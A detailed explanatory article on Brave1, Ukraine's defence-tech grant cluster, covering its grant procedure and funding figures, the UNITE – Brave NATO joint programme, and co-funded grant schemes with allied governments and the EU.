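# Brave1's international partnerships: NATO, allied governments and the Drone Coalition

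## What Brave1 is and how foreign support reaches Ukrainian developers

Brave1 is the Ukrainian government's defence technology cluster. It gives grants to companies that develop drones, ground robots, jamming equipment, missiles and military software, arranges tests of what they build, and connects them with the military units that might use it. The Ukrainian state pays for most of this. Foreign partners add support in three main ways: NATO and Ukraine run a joint grant programme called UNITE – Brave NATO; allied governments and the European Union co-fund other grant programmes; and a coalition of states led by Latvia and the United Kingdom pays for drones for Ukraine. The foreign grant programmes use much of the system that Brave1 uses for its domestic grants.

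### Founding and oversight

Six state bodies founded the Brave1 cluster: the ministries of economy, defence, digital transformation and strategic industries, the General Staff of the Armed Forces, and the National Security and Defence Council. They presented it in Kyiv on 26 April 2023, according to the Ministry of Economy of Ukraine's *Defense tech to become one of the rapid economic growth drivers* (2023). The digital ministry took the lead and built Brave1 on the Ukrainian Startup Fund, which already gave grants to start-ups. The fund then had a little over UAH 100 million to give out, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukraine launches platform for development of innovations in defense sector*. It is now the Innovation Development Fund, and developers sign their grant contracts with it rather than with Brave1.

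Ukraine's state audit office, the Accounting Chamber, found that no legal act defined the term "Brave1" or its limits (Рахункова палата, 2025). It also noted that the digital ministry led defence innovation without formally belonging to the defence sector.

Mykhailo Fedorov, the digital minister who launched Brave1, became defence minister on 14 January 2026, and the cluster's direction shifted with the move. During his term Brave1 added 53 new grant priorities at the defence ministry's direction, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *One billion for explosives, low-cost missiles, and agreements with Airbus and Saab*. Fedorov left on 16 July, and on 19 August parliament appointed Yevhenii Khmara, a major general of the Security Service of Ukraine with more than 15 years in its special operations centre, according to bigmir)net's *Рада призначила Хмару міністром оборони* (2026).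 In practice, two ministries now back Brave1. Both Khmara and the new digital minister, Oksana Ferchuk, spoke for the missile and radar competitions it opened in November 2026, as Компьютерное Обозрение's *Міноборони, Мінцифри та Brave1 запускають грантові конкурси на розробку керованих ракет* shows.

### An ordinary grant, step by step

The fullest public account of the procedure is the Innovation Development Fund's rulebook, *Положення про Грантову програму Brave1* (Фонд розвитку інновацій, May 2024). The fund has since amended it. The Accounting Chamber (Рахункова палата) noted in a 2026 follow-up that, after the audit, the fund added safeguards meant to ensure that its supervisory board considers each application properly and in full. Grant sizes have also changed. The description below therefore follows the 2024 procedure, with later changes included where they are known.

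Before a developer can apply for a grant, the product goes through a defence review. Reviewers give it an overall score and a separate readiness score, which together determine how large a grant the developer may request. In 2024, a score of 4 on both qualified a developer for the smallest grant, UAH 500,000. When Brave1 later introduced grants of UAH 4 million and 8 million, the minimum scores for the larger sums started at 7 overall and 6 for readiness, according to Militarnyi's *Brave1 Increases Defense Tech Grants to UAH 8 Million for Ukrainian Developers*.

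The developer then applies in Ukrainian through the fund's web portal, submitting a budget for one to six months of work and targets with deadlines. The applicant must be either a non-state business registered in Ukraine or a Ukrainian citizen who promises to register one before signing. Companies whose ultimate owners are Russian or Belarusian citizens cannot take part. The criteria do not bar owners from other countries, so a German firm's Ukrainian-registered subsidiary could in principle apply, but the German parent could not.

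Fund staff check the paperwork, usually within two working days. Three experts, anonymous to the applicant, then award up to 5 points for how much the grant would advance the product and up to 5 for whether the team can reach its targets. If the average of the three totals is below 6 out of 10, the fund rejects the application. Otherwise it goes to the supervisory board, which decides by a majority of its full membership. The rulebook has no deadline for the board's decision, though it has one for nearly every other step.

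A successful applicant has 20 working days to open a separate bank account for the grant and supply the remaining documents, including tax and criminal-record certificates. The two sides then sign the grant agreement. The grant can pay for wages (normally no more than half of the budget), materials, equipment, research and trials. It cannot pay for weapons or ammunition, except dummies and training rounds without a warhead.

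The developer builds or improves the prototype and reports on the spending. The fund can reclaim all or part of the grant if the developer gave false information or broke the rules. It can also do so "by decision of the supervisory board", which is a wide power. Delo.ua's *Отримати грант і не створити зброю*, an article on who carries the risk when a weapon does not work, says that an unsuccessful project does not always oblige the manufacturer to return the money. That is sensible for early development, where some projects will fail, but it also means that the number of grants is not a reliable measure of how many working weapons were produced.

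A working prototype doesn't come with an order either. According to UNITED24 Media, after a developer receives a grant, soldiers try the product and give feedback, the developer adapts it, and the product is certified. The government can order it and the armed forces can formally adopt it only after certification. The military decides separately whether to buy, and uses separate money. One way it can buy is through Brave1 Market, an online marketplace for military units. In *BRAVE1 MARKET, A MARKETPLACE OF THE LATEST TECHNOLOGIES FOR THE UKRAINIAN MILITARY*, Ukrinform quotes Brave1's director, Nataliia Kushnerska, as saying that the cluster's new priority is faster deployment on the battlefield and that the marketplace is a means to achieve it.

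The Accounting Chamber's auditors found that some grant-funded products had been codified, which enters them in the military supply catalogue, and that units were receiving them and using them in combat, dev.ua reported. The finding is no more specific about how many. The auditors also criticised unclear performance targets and wanted better selection of projects. Fedorov, then still digital minister, presented the same audit as proof that the grants were effective, in a statement carried by ArmyInform's *Accounting Chamber* (2025). His claim has support in the audit, but it leaves out the complaints about management.

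### How much Brave1 pays

The main programme now offers grants of up to UAH 500,000, 2 million, 4 million or 8 million, depending on how mature the product is. UNITED24 Media put the smallest and largest of these limits at about $12,000 and $200,000. These are modest sums for weapons development, enough to fund a small team for a few months of prototyping.

By mid-September 2026 Brave1 had awarded more than 1,000 grants worth UAH 6.2 billion, or roughly $150 million at the same rate. The figures come from the defence ministry by way of Компьютерное Обозрение's *Brave1 вже профінансував українські defense-розробки на 6,2 млрд грн*, and the breakdown matters more than the total:

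| Type of grant | Number | Value (UAH) |
|---|---|---|
| Main programme | 977 | 2.3 billion |
| Special programme for missiles and AI | 20 | 145 million |
| Competitions for products built to a set specification | 34 | 3.7 billion |
| EU4UA Defence Tech, with EU money | 11 | 81 million |

So 34 projects received about three-fifths of the money. The projects include cruise and ballistic missiles, air defence systems, autonomy and the production of explosives. They received an average of nearly UAH 110 million each, compared with an average grant of about UAH 2.4 million in the main programme. Makers of aerial drones have received 215 of the main-programme grants and makers of ground robots 199.

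The competitions also differ from the ordinary grant. They start with the military's technical specification, and a manufacturer sees the detailed terms only after a compliance check and a signed non-disclosure agreement. The sums on offer are still growing, and the round announced in November 2026 included up to UAH 350 million for a single turbojet engine project.

Older totals are hard to compare with these. ArmyInform reported just over UAH 2.6 billion in December 2025, and about half a year later the defence ministry reported more than UAH 5.8 billion. Spending did rise, and Brave1 made almost 300 grants in the first ten months of 2026, more than in all of 2025. But the auditors had counted contracts worth more than UAH 2.9 billion between January 2024 and June 2025 alone, including UAH 2.2 billion in ten competition contracts. The December figure probably excluded some of those contracts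 or measured money paid rather than money promised.

### The technology readiness scale

Brave1 bases the size of its grants on technology readiness level (TRL). The scale runs from 1, where only a basic principle has been observed, to 9, where the finished system has been proven in operation.

One example is software meant to keep a drone on its target using only the camera after the radio link fails. The pilot of an FPV drone, a small drone flown by watching video from its onboard camera, often loses the picture in the last few hundred metres because a jammer protects the target or the drone has dropped too low for the signal.

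At TRL 1 the developer knows the basic principle that a program can follow an object from one video frame to the next. At TRL 2 there is a design for using this on a drone, and at TRL 3 a first version follows a vehicle in recorded footage. At TRL 4 the camera, the small onboard computer and the software work together on a laboratory bench. At TRL 5 the team tests the parts outside the laboratory, and at TRL 6 it flies a whole prototype over a range, with a moving target and a jammer switched on. At TRL 7 the prototype works in the conditions of actual use, with smoke, bad light and a tired operator. At TRL 8 the final product has passed its qualification tests, and at TRL 9 units have used it successfully in combat.

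Different programmes fund projects at different points on this scale. Brave1's main programme covers the whole development cycle, from checking a concept to a tested product, and pays more as readiness rises, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Brave1 launches new grants for defense technology projects*. A newer special programme, BraveTech EU, pays up to UAH 8 million whatever the starting level, but developers are expected to have a functional prototype at the end. InternetUA's *Brave1 запустив новий етап грантової програми на розробку компонентів для безпілотників* (2026) reported that one round of EU-funded grants was open only to drone components at TRL 3 or 4 and required developers to raise them by at least one level. For the guidance software, that could mean going from recorded footage to a working bench model, so even a fully successful grant can leave the army without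 anything it can use for some time.

The scale also doesn't measure price. Software at TRL 9 may find few buyers if it doubles the cost of a cheap drone, while a less polished product at TRL 7 may already be worth ordering.

### TEST in UKRAINE

Brave1 opened the TEST in UKRAINE scheme to foreign manufacturers in July 2025 so that they could test their drones against Russian jamming and get the opinions of crews who fly every day, neither of which they can easily do at home. At the launch, Brave1 said that a company would send its product to Ukraine and train the users online, Ukrainian forces would try it out, and the company would get reports on how it performed.

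Both sides benefit without a grant. The manufacturer learns what fails, and the Ukrainian military sees foreign equipment before deciding whether it wants any. Such a trial could provide the evidence needed to move the guidance software from TRL 6 to TRL 7. The trial does not commit the military to an order, and a good report from one unit does not show that a factory can make thousands at a price Ukraine can pay.

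TEST in UKRAINE also serves joint projects that include Ukrainian companies. Teams that win grants from UNITE – Brave NATO must use it to test what they develop, according to InternetUA's *Brave1 та НАТО виділяють до 1 млн євро на спільні оборонні розробки* (2026). Foreign manufacturers that come to the scheme on their own have no such grant.

### Grants, purchases and access to testing

Foreign support for Ukrainian drone makers thus comes in three forms, and press releases often run them together under the word "support".

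Development grants are the form of support designed to pay Ukrainian developers directly for work they have yet to do, before there is a product to sell. UNITE – Brave NATO and the programmes with allied governments offer these grants, and since June 2026 they have had common Ukrainian rules under the name Brave International, according to Алєксєєв (2026) in *Україна відкриває міжнародні грантові конкурси для defense tech*. EU4UA Defence Tech also offers development grants, and takes applications through the same web portal as Brave1's ordinary grants. Its winners also go through a compliance review and a defence assessment, but representatives of the EU's Defence Innovation Office in Kyiv sit on the selection committee with the Ukrainian members, according to EEAS's *EU4UA Defence Tech*.

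The Drone Coalition works mainly by buying finished drones. A purchase brings money to a Ukrainian company only if the buyer orders from one that has a product ready to deliver, so a team still at TRL 4 gets nothing. For an established manufacturer, a purchase can be worth far more than any grant. By December 2025, military units had ordered equipment worth UAH 10 billion through Brave1 Market, several times what Brave1 then said it had given out in grants.

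Access to testing pays the developer nothing. Its value lies in the data, and for a foreign company perhaps in a later sale.

Of the three, foreign development grants were still very small in the defence ministry's September 2026 breakdown. The 11 EU-funded awards made up about 1.3% of everything Brave1 had granted since 2023.

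## The joint grant programme with NATO

UNITE – Brave NATO funds pairs of companies, one Ukrainian and one from a NATO country, to finish technology that already works as a prototype. UNITE is short for Ukraine-NATO Innovation, Technology and Engineering. NATO and Ukraine announced the programme on 25 November 2025, with €10 million for a first competition and up to €50 million to follow if that went well. A year later, applicants had submitted initial applications, but no winners had been announced publicly.

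### Who pays and who decides

NATO and Ukraine each put up €5 million. In its launch statement, NATO said that its half would come from the Comprehensive Assistance Package for Ukraine (CAP), a trust fund, and Ukraine's half from the country's digital ministry. NATO explained in March 2026 that CAP pays the allied companies and Ukraine pays its own. A Ukrainian developer that wins a "NATO" grant therefore gets its money from the Ukrainian government, while NATO's half funds the developer's allied partner.

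CAP money is also subject to restrictions on non-lethal assistance, according to the Brave1 press release in EDR Magazine's *Brave1 and NATO launch first round of UNITE program — Brave NATO* (2026). These restrictions fit awkwardly with a competition partly about destroying drones. An allied company could presumably charge for a radar or tracking software more easily than for a warhead, but the release doesn't define what counts as non-lethal.

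Brave1 coordinates the Ukrainian side, hosts the web portal and checks the applicants. The NATO Communications and Information Agency (NCIA), which buys and runs the alliance's communications and computer systems, manages the first competition for NATO. Experts from both sides evaluate the proposals together, and NCIA awards the contracts. Public descriptions differ on the extent of NCIA's role. NCIA (2026) said it would award contracts worth the full €10 million, while NCIA's *Notification of Procurement Opportunity* (2025) describes contracts with NATO companies, with Ukraine seeking to match the funding for Ukrainian companies. Each team may well end up with two agreements, one for each funder.

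Ukraine largely decides what the money is for. Under the NCIA notice, competitions must address capability gaps or interoperability needs that Ukraine has communicated to NATO. Iryna Zabolotna, Brave1's chief operating officer, told 24 Kanal in August 2026 that Ukraine supplies the list of priorities for every international programme, and described the partners' acceptance of this as a big victory.

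### From finding a partner to a field test

An allied company can take part only if its country's delegation to NATO nominates it and certifies that it has the money, skills and security clearance for the work. NCIA's *Notification of Procurement Opportunity* (2026) listed 138 nominations in February. By 22 June, when NCIA closed the list for the first round, there were more than 300, from 27 of NATO's 32 members. Canada's entries had risen from 2 to 58. The list includes large arms manufacturers such as BAE Systems and Thales, small drone start-ups, and consultancies such as Deloitte and PwC, and a few companies appear twice. Listed companies may bid, but many probably never will.

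To find a partner, companies register on the matchmaking portal and go through a compliance check. They can then browse profiles and filter them by category. Ukrainian companies can approach only foreign ones, and vice versa. If both companies express interest, the portal releases their contact details and they continue the discussion themselves. Companies that already have a partner can skip this stage.

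The Ukrainian partner then files an expression of interest for both companies through Prozorro, Ukraine's state procurement platform. Applicants to the July 2026 call had five business days, from 28 July to 3 August, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *UNITE*. The Ukrainian company had to upload an extract from the state company register, details of its ownership, separate letters confirming that it met the requirements and that it had a partner from a NATO country, and a signed accession to a non-disclosure agreement. The paperwork was light, but five days is hardly enough to find a partner, so the window suited teams that had already formed.

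Brave1 reviews the applications and adds the teams that pass to a register of qualified applicants. Only these teams may submit a full joint proposal, which the experts evaluate. Winners must test their product through TEST in UKRAINE, the last stage of the project. Under NCIA's original notice, the contract's deliverables were a live demonstration and an accompanying report.

### The five topics and what €10 million can pay for

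The July call had five topics:

- active protection systems against FPV drones, which would detect an incoming drone and stop it close to its target;
- cheaper ways to stop Shaheds, the long-range attack drones that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities;
- electromagnetic support for signals intelligence, meaning equipment that finds and identifies enemy radio signals;
- electromagnetic attack on FPV drones, mainly jamming;
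- high-altitude platforms.

Brave1 listed a sixth topic, autonomous guidance, in March, but it was not in the July call. Secure frontline communications was one of the three aims at the launch but did not become a separate topic.

Applicants need a working prototype at about TRL 7, and the programme supports its development up to TRL 8. That single step is often expensive, because a prototype that its own designer can keep flying is still far from a product that a factory can build consistently.

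Each partner can receive up to €250,000 or €500,000, depending on the type of technology, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine and NATO are funding joint teams* (2026). A project with maximum funding therefore costs €500,000 or €1 million, so the €10 million budget would pay for 10 to 20 projects, or two to four for each of the five topics. It could pay for somewhat more if teams ask for less than the maximum.

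For the Ukrainian partner, €500,000 is nearly three times Brave1's largest ordinary grant, but only about a fifth of the average award in its competitions for products built to a military specification. It could pay for finishing and testing a jammer, but not for building a production line.

### The timetable

NATO and Ukraine originally promised joint bids in February 2026 and winners in the spring. NCIA has since moved its planned dates twice:

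| NCIA notice | Call opens | Call closes | Contracts awarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 November 2025 | 9 February 2026 | 30 April 2026 | 29 May 2026 |
| 23 February 2026 | April 2026 | May 2026 | June 2026 |
| 22 June 2026 | July 2026 | August 2026 | September 2026 |

NCIA's competition page, *Ukraine-NATO Innovation, Technology & Engineering (UNITE BRAVE NATO) Programme* (2025), later specified the last set of dates as 31 July, 31 August and 30 September.

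The portal opened for matchmaking in March, and applications opened on 28 July, more than five months after the date in the first notice. According to the launch statement, the winners were to be named at a NATO-Ukraine forum, which NATO then scheduled for 1–2 June in Vilnius, eight weeks before anyone could apply. In the spring, the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukraine and NATO launch UNITE — BRAVE NATO* moved the announcement to the summer, but that date passed too. As of early December 2026, neither NATO nor Brave1 appears to have published the number of applicants, named a winner or announced a signed contract.

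NCIA gives no reason for the delays in its notices. One likely cause is legal. The Ukrainian side may have had no settled way of paying its half before the Brave International rules came in late June. Prime Minister Yuliia Svyrydenko said then that the rules gave a "green light" to launch joint competitions quickly, as Алєксєєв reported, and applications for UNITE – Brave NATO opened a month later. NCIA was also still accepting nominations of allied companies until at least mid-March, which alone would have ruled out a February start.

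The planned rise to €50 million has become vaguer over time. At the launch, NATO gave that figure as a possible total for 2026. By July, the rise "could" happen if the pilot succeeded, with no date given. NCIA wrote in April that work on further competitions was under way, but nobody seems to have announced that the extra money has been released, and with the pilot unfinished in December, it seems unlikely that it could be spent in 2026. At the present grant limits, €50 million would pay for 50 to 100 projects. The commentator Fadieieva, in Novyny.LIVE's *UNITE Brave NATO opens the door for Ukrainian defence startups*, argued that it would also let the programme support batch production and move products into military units, which the pilot's funding can't do.

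### Other links with NATO

Brave1 and its developers have several other ties to the alliance, and some have produced contracts sooner than UNITE – Brave NATO has.

The NATO-Ukraine Defence Innovators Forum is an event where a company may meet a partner or an investor, but the forum itself doesn't award money. NATO's published programme for the 2026 forum consists of panels and talks on subjects such as how governments support innovation and what developers can learn from the battlefield.

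The Defence Innovation Accelerator for the North Atlantic (DIANA) is NATO's programme for start-ups. It offers selected innovators up to €400,000 each, according to NATO's *Innovation Support Mechanisms*. On 29 October 2026, DIANA and Ukraine signed a memorandum of understanding on developing and testing technology together (NATO, 2026). The memorandum gives Ukrainian companies access to DIANA's competitions and grants, more than 200 test sites and a network of private investors, h.ua reported. Ukraine is the first NATO partner country to have such an agreement, but no Ukrainian company seems to have received a DIANA grant under it so far.

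The NATO-Ukraine Joint Analysis, Training and Education Centre (JATEC) has produced more results. It studies the lessons of the war and runs competitions with Allied Command Transformation, the NATO command that works on how the alliance will fight in future. Two Ukrainian companies won research contracts in JATEC's first year, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *AI solutions against Shahed drones, a 'drone wall', and autonomous defence systems*. Ukrinform's *NATO defense tenders admit Ukrainian companies for first time* describes such contracts as the first that Ukrainian companies had signed with the command. Ukraine can also post service members to JATEC under a separate arrangement, according to the ministry's *Military support and interoperability*. This may improve the centre's advice, but it does not fund developers.

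JATEC's best-known competition, in 2025, was for ways to stop FPV drones that trail a fibre-optic cable. The pilot's commands travel down the cable, so there is no radio link to jam. The competition drew 162 entries, a record for the NATO Innovation Challenge series, and 42 of them came from Ukraine, according to Odessa Journal's *Ukraine submitted a quarter of all applications to NATO's innovation competition*. DONS, a start-up from the Brave1 cluster, reached the top three. In its review of JATEC's first year, the defence ministry wrote that CAP-funded contracts were still being arranged for the winners of this competition and of another on glide bombs.

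Entrants in a 2026 competition had to propose ways to keep enemy airfields out of use for long periods, for example by hitting aircraft, runways and fuel stores. Entries closed on 20 July, and winners could receive up to €250,000 after demonstrating their solution, according to InternetUA's *До €250 тисяч на оборонні розробки* (2026). Uriadovyi Kurier, the Ukrainian government's newspaper, reported that by September there were winners from Czechia, Poland and Ukraine. UNITE – Brave NATO opened for applications eight days after entries to that competition closed.

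In November, Alyona Hetmanchuk, the head of Ukraine's mission to NATO, said that two Ukrainian companies had won NATO tenders, according to Safronov (2026) in *Two Ukrainian Companies Win NATO Tenders for the First Time*. The wins were not a result of UNITE – Brave NATO. Hetmanchuk credited a mechanism that another body, the NATO Support and Procurement Agency, had created to let Ukrainian companies into its purchasing. Safronov names neither the companies nor the value of the contracts.

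### The argument over mandatory teams

Ukraine and NATO reserved the €10 million for pairs of Ukrainian and allied companies, arguing that each side has something the other lacks. Ukrainian developers know what currently works against Russian jamming, while allied companies often have the factories, quality control and customers. The Ukrainian government's stated aim, in Digital State's *NATO and Ukraine launch EUR10M defense innovation programme*, is to adapt battlefield-tested products to NATO standards and build them into the alliance's defences. NATO's deputy secretary general, Radmila Shekerinska, stressed that the alliance also learns from the war as it happens. Hetmanchuk has argued that helping Ukrainian companies find allied partners brings them into NATO's defence industry.

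These are all officials with a stake in the programme. The most detailed criticism is an unsigned commentary, Defence Matters' *Ukraine–NATO Grants Turn Counter-Drone Lessons Into Joint Production*, which supports pairing companies but lists many ways the pairs could go wrong. The two companies have to agree on who owns the design, who may export and manufacture it, and who is liable if it fails. Negotiating these terms from scratch could cost far too much for a €1 million project, so the commentary recommends standard terms. Novyny.LIVE likewise advised teams to settle intellectual property and access to data before applying.

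Battlefield data is a harder problem because allied engineers need to know how the product failed, and that information can expose Ukrainian tactics. A large company might also acquire a start-up's technology cheaply and then hold it back to protect its own products. Even the equal split could cause problems, since one partner may bear most of the manufacturing cost.

It is hard to tell from the programme's record so far whether pairs of companies are slow. The months of delay came before any team could apply, so they were due to the governments and NCIA. The winners of the fibre-optic competition also had to wait for contracts, and the published accounts of that competition mention no requirement for a foreign partner. If anything, these cases suggest that public contracting is slow in general, and a pair of companies then has its own negotiations to complete as well.

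The benefits depend heavily on which companies pair up. A Ukrainian maker of jammers could gain a production line by pairing with an electronics manufacturer, whereas pairing with a consultancy would meet the nationality rule but provide no factory. The experts who evaluate the proposals will have to distinguish between such pairs. Companies can also enter the NATO market by other routes. The two that won tenders in November did so through the procurement agency.

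The most serious concern is that nobody may buy the systems the programme produces. Neither the July call nor NCIA's notices commits anyone to order a product that passes its test. Defence Matters warned that a successful demonstration without a buyer only "creates another prototype". Ukraine could order a good system through its own channels, but an allied partner that joined to sell to NATO armies would still have to win those sales country by country or through a NATO tender.

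## Grant programmes co-funded with allied governments and the European Union

Brave1 has announced joint grant programmes with Norway, France, Germany, Lithuania and the Netherlands, and takes part in two EU-funded schemes. The Norwegian, French and Dutch programmes have planned budgets of €20 million each, and the larger EU scheme, BraveTech EU, could reach €100 million, half of it from Ukraine. But in the breakdown of grants that Ukraine's defence ministry published in September 2026, the only foreign-funded awards came from EU4UA Defence Tech, a €3.3 million EU scheme.

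### What the June 2026 rules made possible

Brave1's ordinary grants go only to businesses registered in Ukraine, an obstacle for a programme meant to fund French or Norwegian companies as well. On 24 June 2026 the Cabinet removed this obstacle with Resolution No. 829, which added a separate procedure for grants with foreign financing. The resolution is the legal basis of Brave International, the framework that also covers UNITE – Brave NATO.

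Under the resolution, the Innovation Development Fund can run a competition with a foreign state body and give grants to companies registered in either country. Foreign companies face much the same ownership tests as Ukrainian ones, including bars on Russian or Belarusian owners and on subsidiaries in those countries. They can enter with a product at any stage of readiness. The general rules allow them to partner with a Ukrainian company but don't require it.

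The fund can pay Ukrainian companies from both its own money and the partner's, but it can pay foreign companies only from the partner's. Alternatively, the partner can pay its own companies directly for their share of a joint product. Either way, the Ukrainian state does not subsidise foreign manufacturers.

The Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Over €100 million for defense technologies* lists a 50/50 funding split among the core elements of Brave International, along with joint governance, access for foreign companies and mandatory testing in Ukraine. The split is a policy that the resolution doesn't require. Each partnership agreement sets the partner's contribution, so a wealthy ally could pay more than half without any change to the rules.

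The resolution caps grants at UAH 900 million (about $22 million) per recipient. That is more than 100 times Brave1's largest ordinary grant, and one grant of that size would use up nearly all of a €20 million programme. In practice, the limits will be set in the agreements with each partner, and the limit in the French agreement is €1 million.

Two other provisions strongly affect the timetable. The fund cannot hold a competition until it has signed a partnership agreement that settles how much the partner will pay and on what terms. A letter of intent to set up a programme is not enough. The resolution also exempts tests under these programmes from Ukraine's ordinary procedure for trials of weapons and military equipment, which should save time.

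Every grant contract requires testing in Ukraine. A military unit tries the product and writes a report. Copies go to the developer, the fund and the partner government, for which the report may be worth more than the product.

### How a joint competition chooses its winners

In the Dutch programme announced in July 2026, for example, expert panels from both countries are to assess the applications and executive boards are to make the final funding decisions, according to the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *€20 million for innovation*. The resolution provides for an expert group and an "executive competition council", which appear to be the same bodies under other names.

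Suppose a Ukrainian maker of interceptor drones and a Dutch software company want to develop automatic target tracking together. The Innovation Development Fund would check that the Ukrainian company is eligible, and the Dutch side would do the same for the Dutch company. The experts would then score the application and rank it against the others. After that, the two companies would present the project to the executive board, which would recommend winners based on the scores and presentations.

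Each country proposes half of the board, and a representative of the foreign partner chairs it. The board decides by a simple majority of the members present, and the chair's vote breaks ties, so the Dutch would win a tie along national lines.

Ukraine has a check on this because the fund's supervisory board must approve the executive board's list. The resolution allows the supervisory board to fund projects on the list but not to add others, so Ukraine can block a project that the Dutch want but cannot approve one that they have voted down. The ministry's description of the executive boards' decisions as final therefore seems a little too strong, at least for the money that the fund pays out.

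Before signing, the companies would have to show that their budgeted prices matched market prices. The Ukrainian company would then sign a grant contract with the fund. The Dutch company could either sign with the fund, for a grant financed with Dutch money, or sign directly with the Dutch side.

Ukraine also has influence much earlier, when the two sides choose the topics. The choice depends on the partnership agreement and on information from Ukraine's defence ministry, and the supervisory board must approve it.

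### The five government programmes

The programmes have reached quite different stages, which the similar names and launch announcements tend to hide:

| Partner | Partner body | Document | Total budget | Main topics | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | Defence ministry and its research institute, FFI | Memorandum, 7 October 2025 | €20 million | Drones, AI, cybersecurity | No competition by late June 2026 |
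| France | Defence Innovation Agency (AID) | Letter of intent, February 2026; agreement, June 2026 | €20 million | Missiles, unmanned systems, defence against aerial threats | First competition planned for September 2026 |
| Germany | Defence ministry | Letter of intent, 11 May 2026 | None stated | Drones, AI, lasers, communications, missiles | Letter of intent |
| Lithuania | Defence ministry | Letter of intent, 1 June 2026 | None stated | Drones, electronic warfare, AI, communications | Letter of intent |
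| Netherlands | Defence ministry | Launch announcement, July 2026 | €20 million expected | Drones, robots, missiles, AI, electronic warfare | Joint boards and panels still to be set up in July |

Norway was the first partner government. It signed a memorandum with Ukraine in Kyiv (Nordic Defence Sector, *Norway and Ukraine launch defense technology cooperation*), and the two governments planned to start the first stage by the end of 2025 (Digital State UA, *Brave–Norway*). Six months after that date, the Ukrainian government was still adopting the rules for such competitions.

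The Norwegian arrangement could be unusually good for Ukrainian developers because Norway's money could go directly to them. Norway is to provide its €10 million through the Innovation Development Fund, according to European Pravda's *Ukraine and Norway launch €20m programme to develop defence technologies* (2025). The fund may pay Ukrainian companies with a partner's money. In UNITE – Brave NATO, by contrast, Ukraine pays its own companies and NATO's half goes to allied companies.

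**France** has gone furthest in formal agreements. Under the February letter of intent, the programme was to launch in the second quarter of 2026, according to Censor.NET's *Ukraine and France to launch Brave France initiative to support defence startups*. In June, Brave1 and the French agency signed an agreement at the Eurosatory arms fair in Paris, with each side contributing €10 million. They were still setting up the executive board and settling the priorities then, Odessa Journal's *Brave1 and France launch €20 million defense innovation grant programme* reported. The budget would cover at least 20 grants of up to €1 million each.

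The first round of EU4UA Defence Tech took about four months from the opening of applications to the announcement of winners. If the French competition opens in September as planned and takes the same time, its winners would be announced in January 2027.

**Germany and Lithuania** have committed to less. The Ukrainian Ministry of Defence announced their letters of intent in *Ukraine and Germany launch Brave Germany* and *Ukraine and Lithuania Announce the Launch of Brave Lithuania*. It described topics and promised grants but gave no budget. Both announcements use the word "launch", although neither programme can hold a competition until there is a partnership agreement.

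Germany's plans for start-ups are separate from its much larger military aid. When Boris Pistorius, the German defence minister, signed the letter in Kyiv, his Ukrainian counterpart also thanked Germany for more than $1 billion towards medium- and long-range strike capabilities and for financing interceptor drones. Press reports also describe a German purchase of 5,000 AI-enabled strike drones for Ukraine. This aid pays for finished weapons for the armed forces, and a start-up with a prototype can't apply for it.

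Sweden may become the sixth partner, but the steps reported so far do not amount to a grant fund. It signed a letter of intent with Ukraine on innovation in general in November 2025, according to the Swedish Ministry of Defence's *Sweden and Ukraine deepen innovation cooperation* (2025). "Brave Sweden" was still a Ukrainian proposal in May 2026, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine proposes "Brave Sweden" to Stockholm and moves toward finalizing Gripen contracts* (2026). The Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Air defence, radars, electronic warfare, and drones* describes Brave1 as only considering a co-financed programme.

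Four of the five announced programmes list AI as a topic. The French programme doesn't, although a project on unmanned systems could easily include it. The announcements don't specify what the AI should do, and applicants will only find out when the detailed terms of each competition appear.

The launch announcements name no winners or payments. Brave1's September figures also suggest that it had awarded nothing under these programmes by then, since the ministry's breakdown has no category for programmes with allied governments. A partner might have paid its own companies directly without the money appearing in those figures, but that seems unlikely before the first joint competitions.

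### What the "over €100 million" includes

When the government adopted the new rules, it put the budget of the first programmes and "support instruments" under Brave International at more than €100 million. The defence ministry's announcement has no breakdown. According to dev.ua's *Brave1 will now be able to fund defense startups from other countries*, Oleksandr Bornyakov, then acting digital minister, described the sum as money for grants from Brave1 and the partner countries, so it includes Ukraine's own contributions. If Ukraine and its partners contributed equally, more than €50 million would be foreign money.

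In June, the published budgets totalled €50 million, half of the €100 million figure. The Norwegian and French programmes had €20 million each, and the first UNITE – Brave NATO competition had €10 million. The Dutch programme came later. If officials counted the €50 million that UNITE – Brave NATO might eventually receive, the total would be €90 million, and unpublished German and Lithuanian budgets could make up the rest. They may instead have counted some of the EU schemes. Either way, the €100 million was a plan and included money that nobody had yet committed to a particular project.

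If the Dutch programme reaches its expected size, it would add another €20 million and bring Ukraine's share of the Norwegian, French and Dutch programmes alone to €30 million. This is one reason to be careful about treating each new partner as a gain for Ukrainian developers. If the partner's money goes mainly to its own companies, Ukrainian developers will largely receive money that their government could have given them anyway. The benefit would have to come from the foreign company's technology or factories, or from a better chance of selling abroad.

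### EU4UA Defence Tech

The EU pays for all of the grants in EU4UA Defence Tech, and they go to Ukrainian developers. Brave1 runs the scheme with the Better Regulation Delivery Office (BRDO), a Ukrainian non-governmental organisation. It began in September 2025, ends in February 2027 and has held three rounds:

| Round | Applications | Products | Readiness | Grants on offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
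| 1 | 1 December 2025 to 14 January 2026 | High-speed interceptor drones and radars | TRL 5–6 at the start | Up to €150,000; 12 companies selected |
| 2 | From 30 April 2026 | Motors, flight controllers, cameras, thermal imagers, onboard computers, sensors | Target of TRL 4–5 | 11 of up to €75,000 |
| 3 | Until 21 August 2026 | Propellers, battery packs, power electronics, airframes | TRL 3–4 at the start | 20 of up to €33,000 |

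EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service, and Militarnyi's *Interceptors & Radar Systems* describe the first round. Odessa Journal's *Ukraine launches EU4UA Defence Tech grants for drone component development* covers the second, and the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *EU4UA Defence Tech launches new grant round for UAV component prototypes* covers the third. If every grant were at its maximum, the three rounds would cost €3.285 million, almost exactly the scheme's budget, so there is no obvious room for a fourth.

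The first round sought interceptors that could fly at up to 450 km/h, fast enough to catch Shaheds. Brave1 had announced the 12 winners by 10 April 2026, when Militär Aktuell published *EU funds twelve technologies to protect Ukrainian airspace* (2026). Neither that article nor Militarnyi's names the companies.

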